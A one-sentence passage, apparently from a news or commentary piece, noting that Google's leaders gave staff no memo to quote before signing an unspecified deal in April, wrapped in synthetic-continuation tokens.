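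Google's leaders gave their staff no such memo to quote before they signed their own deal in April.
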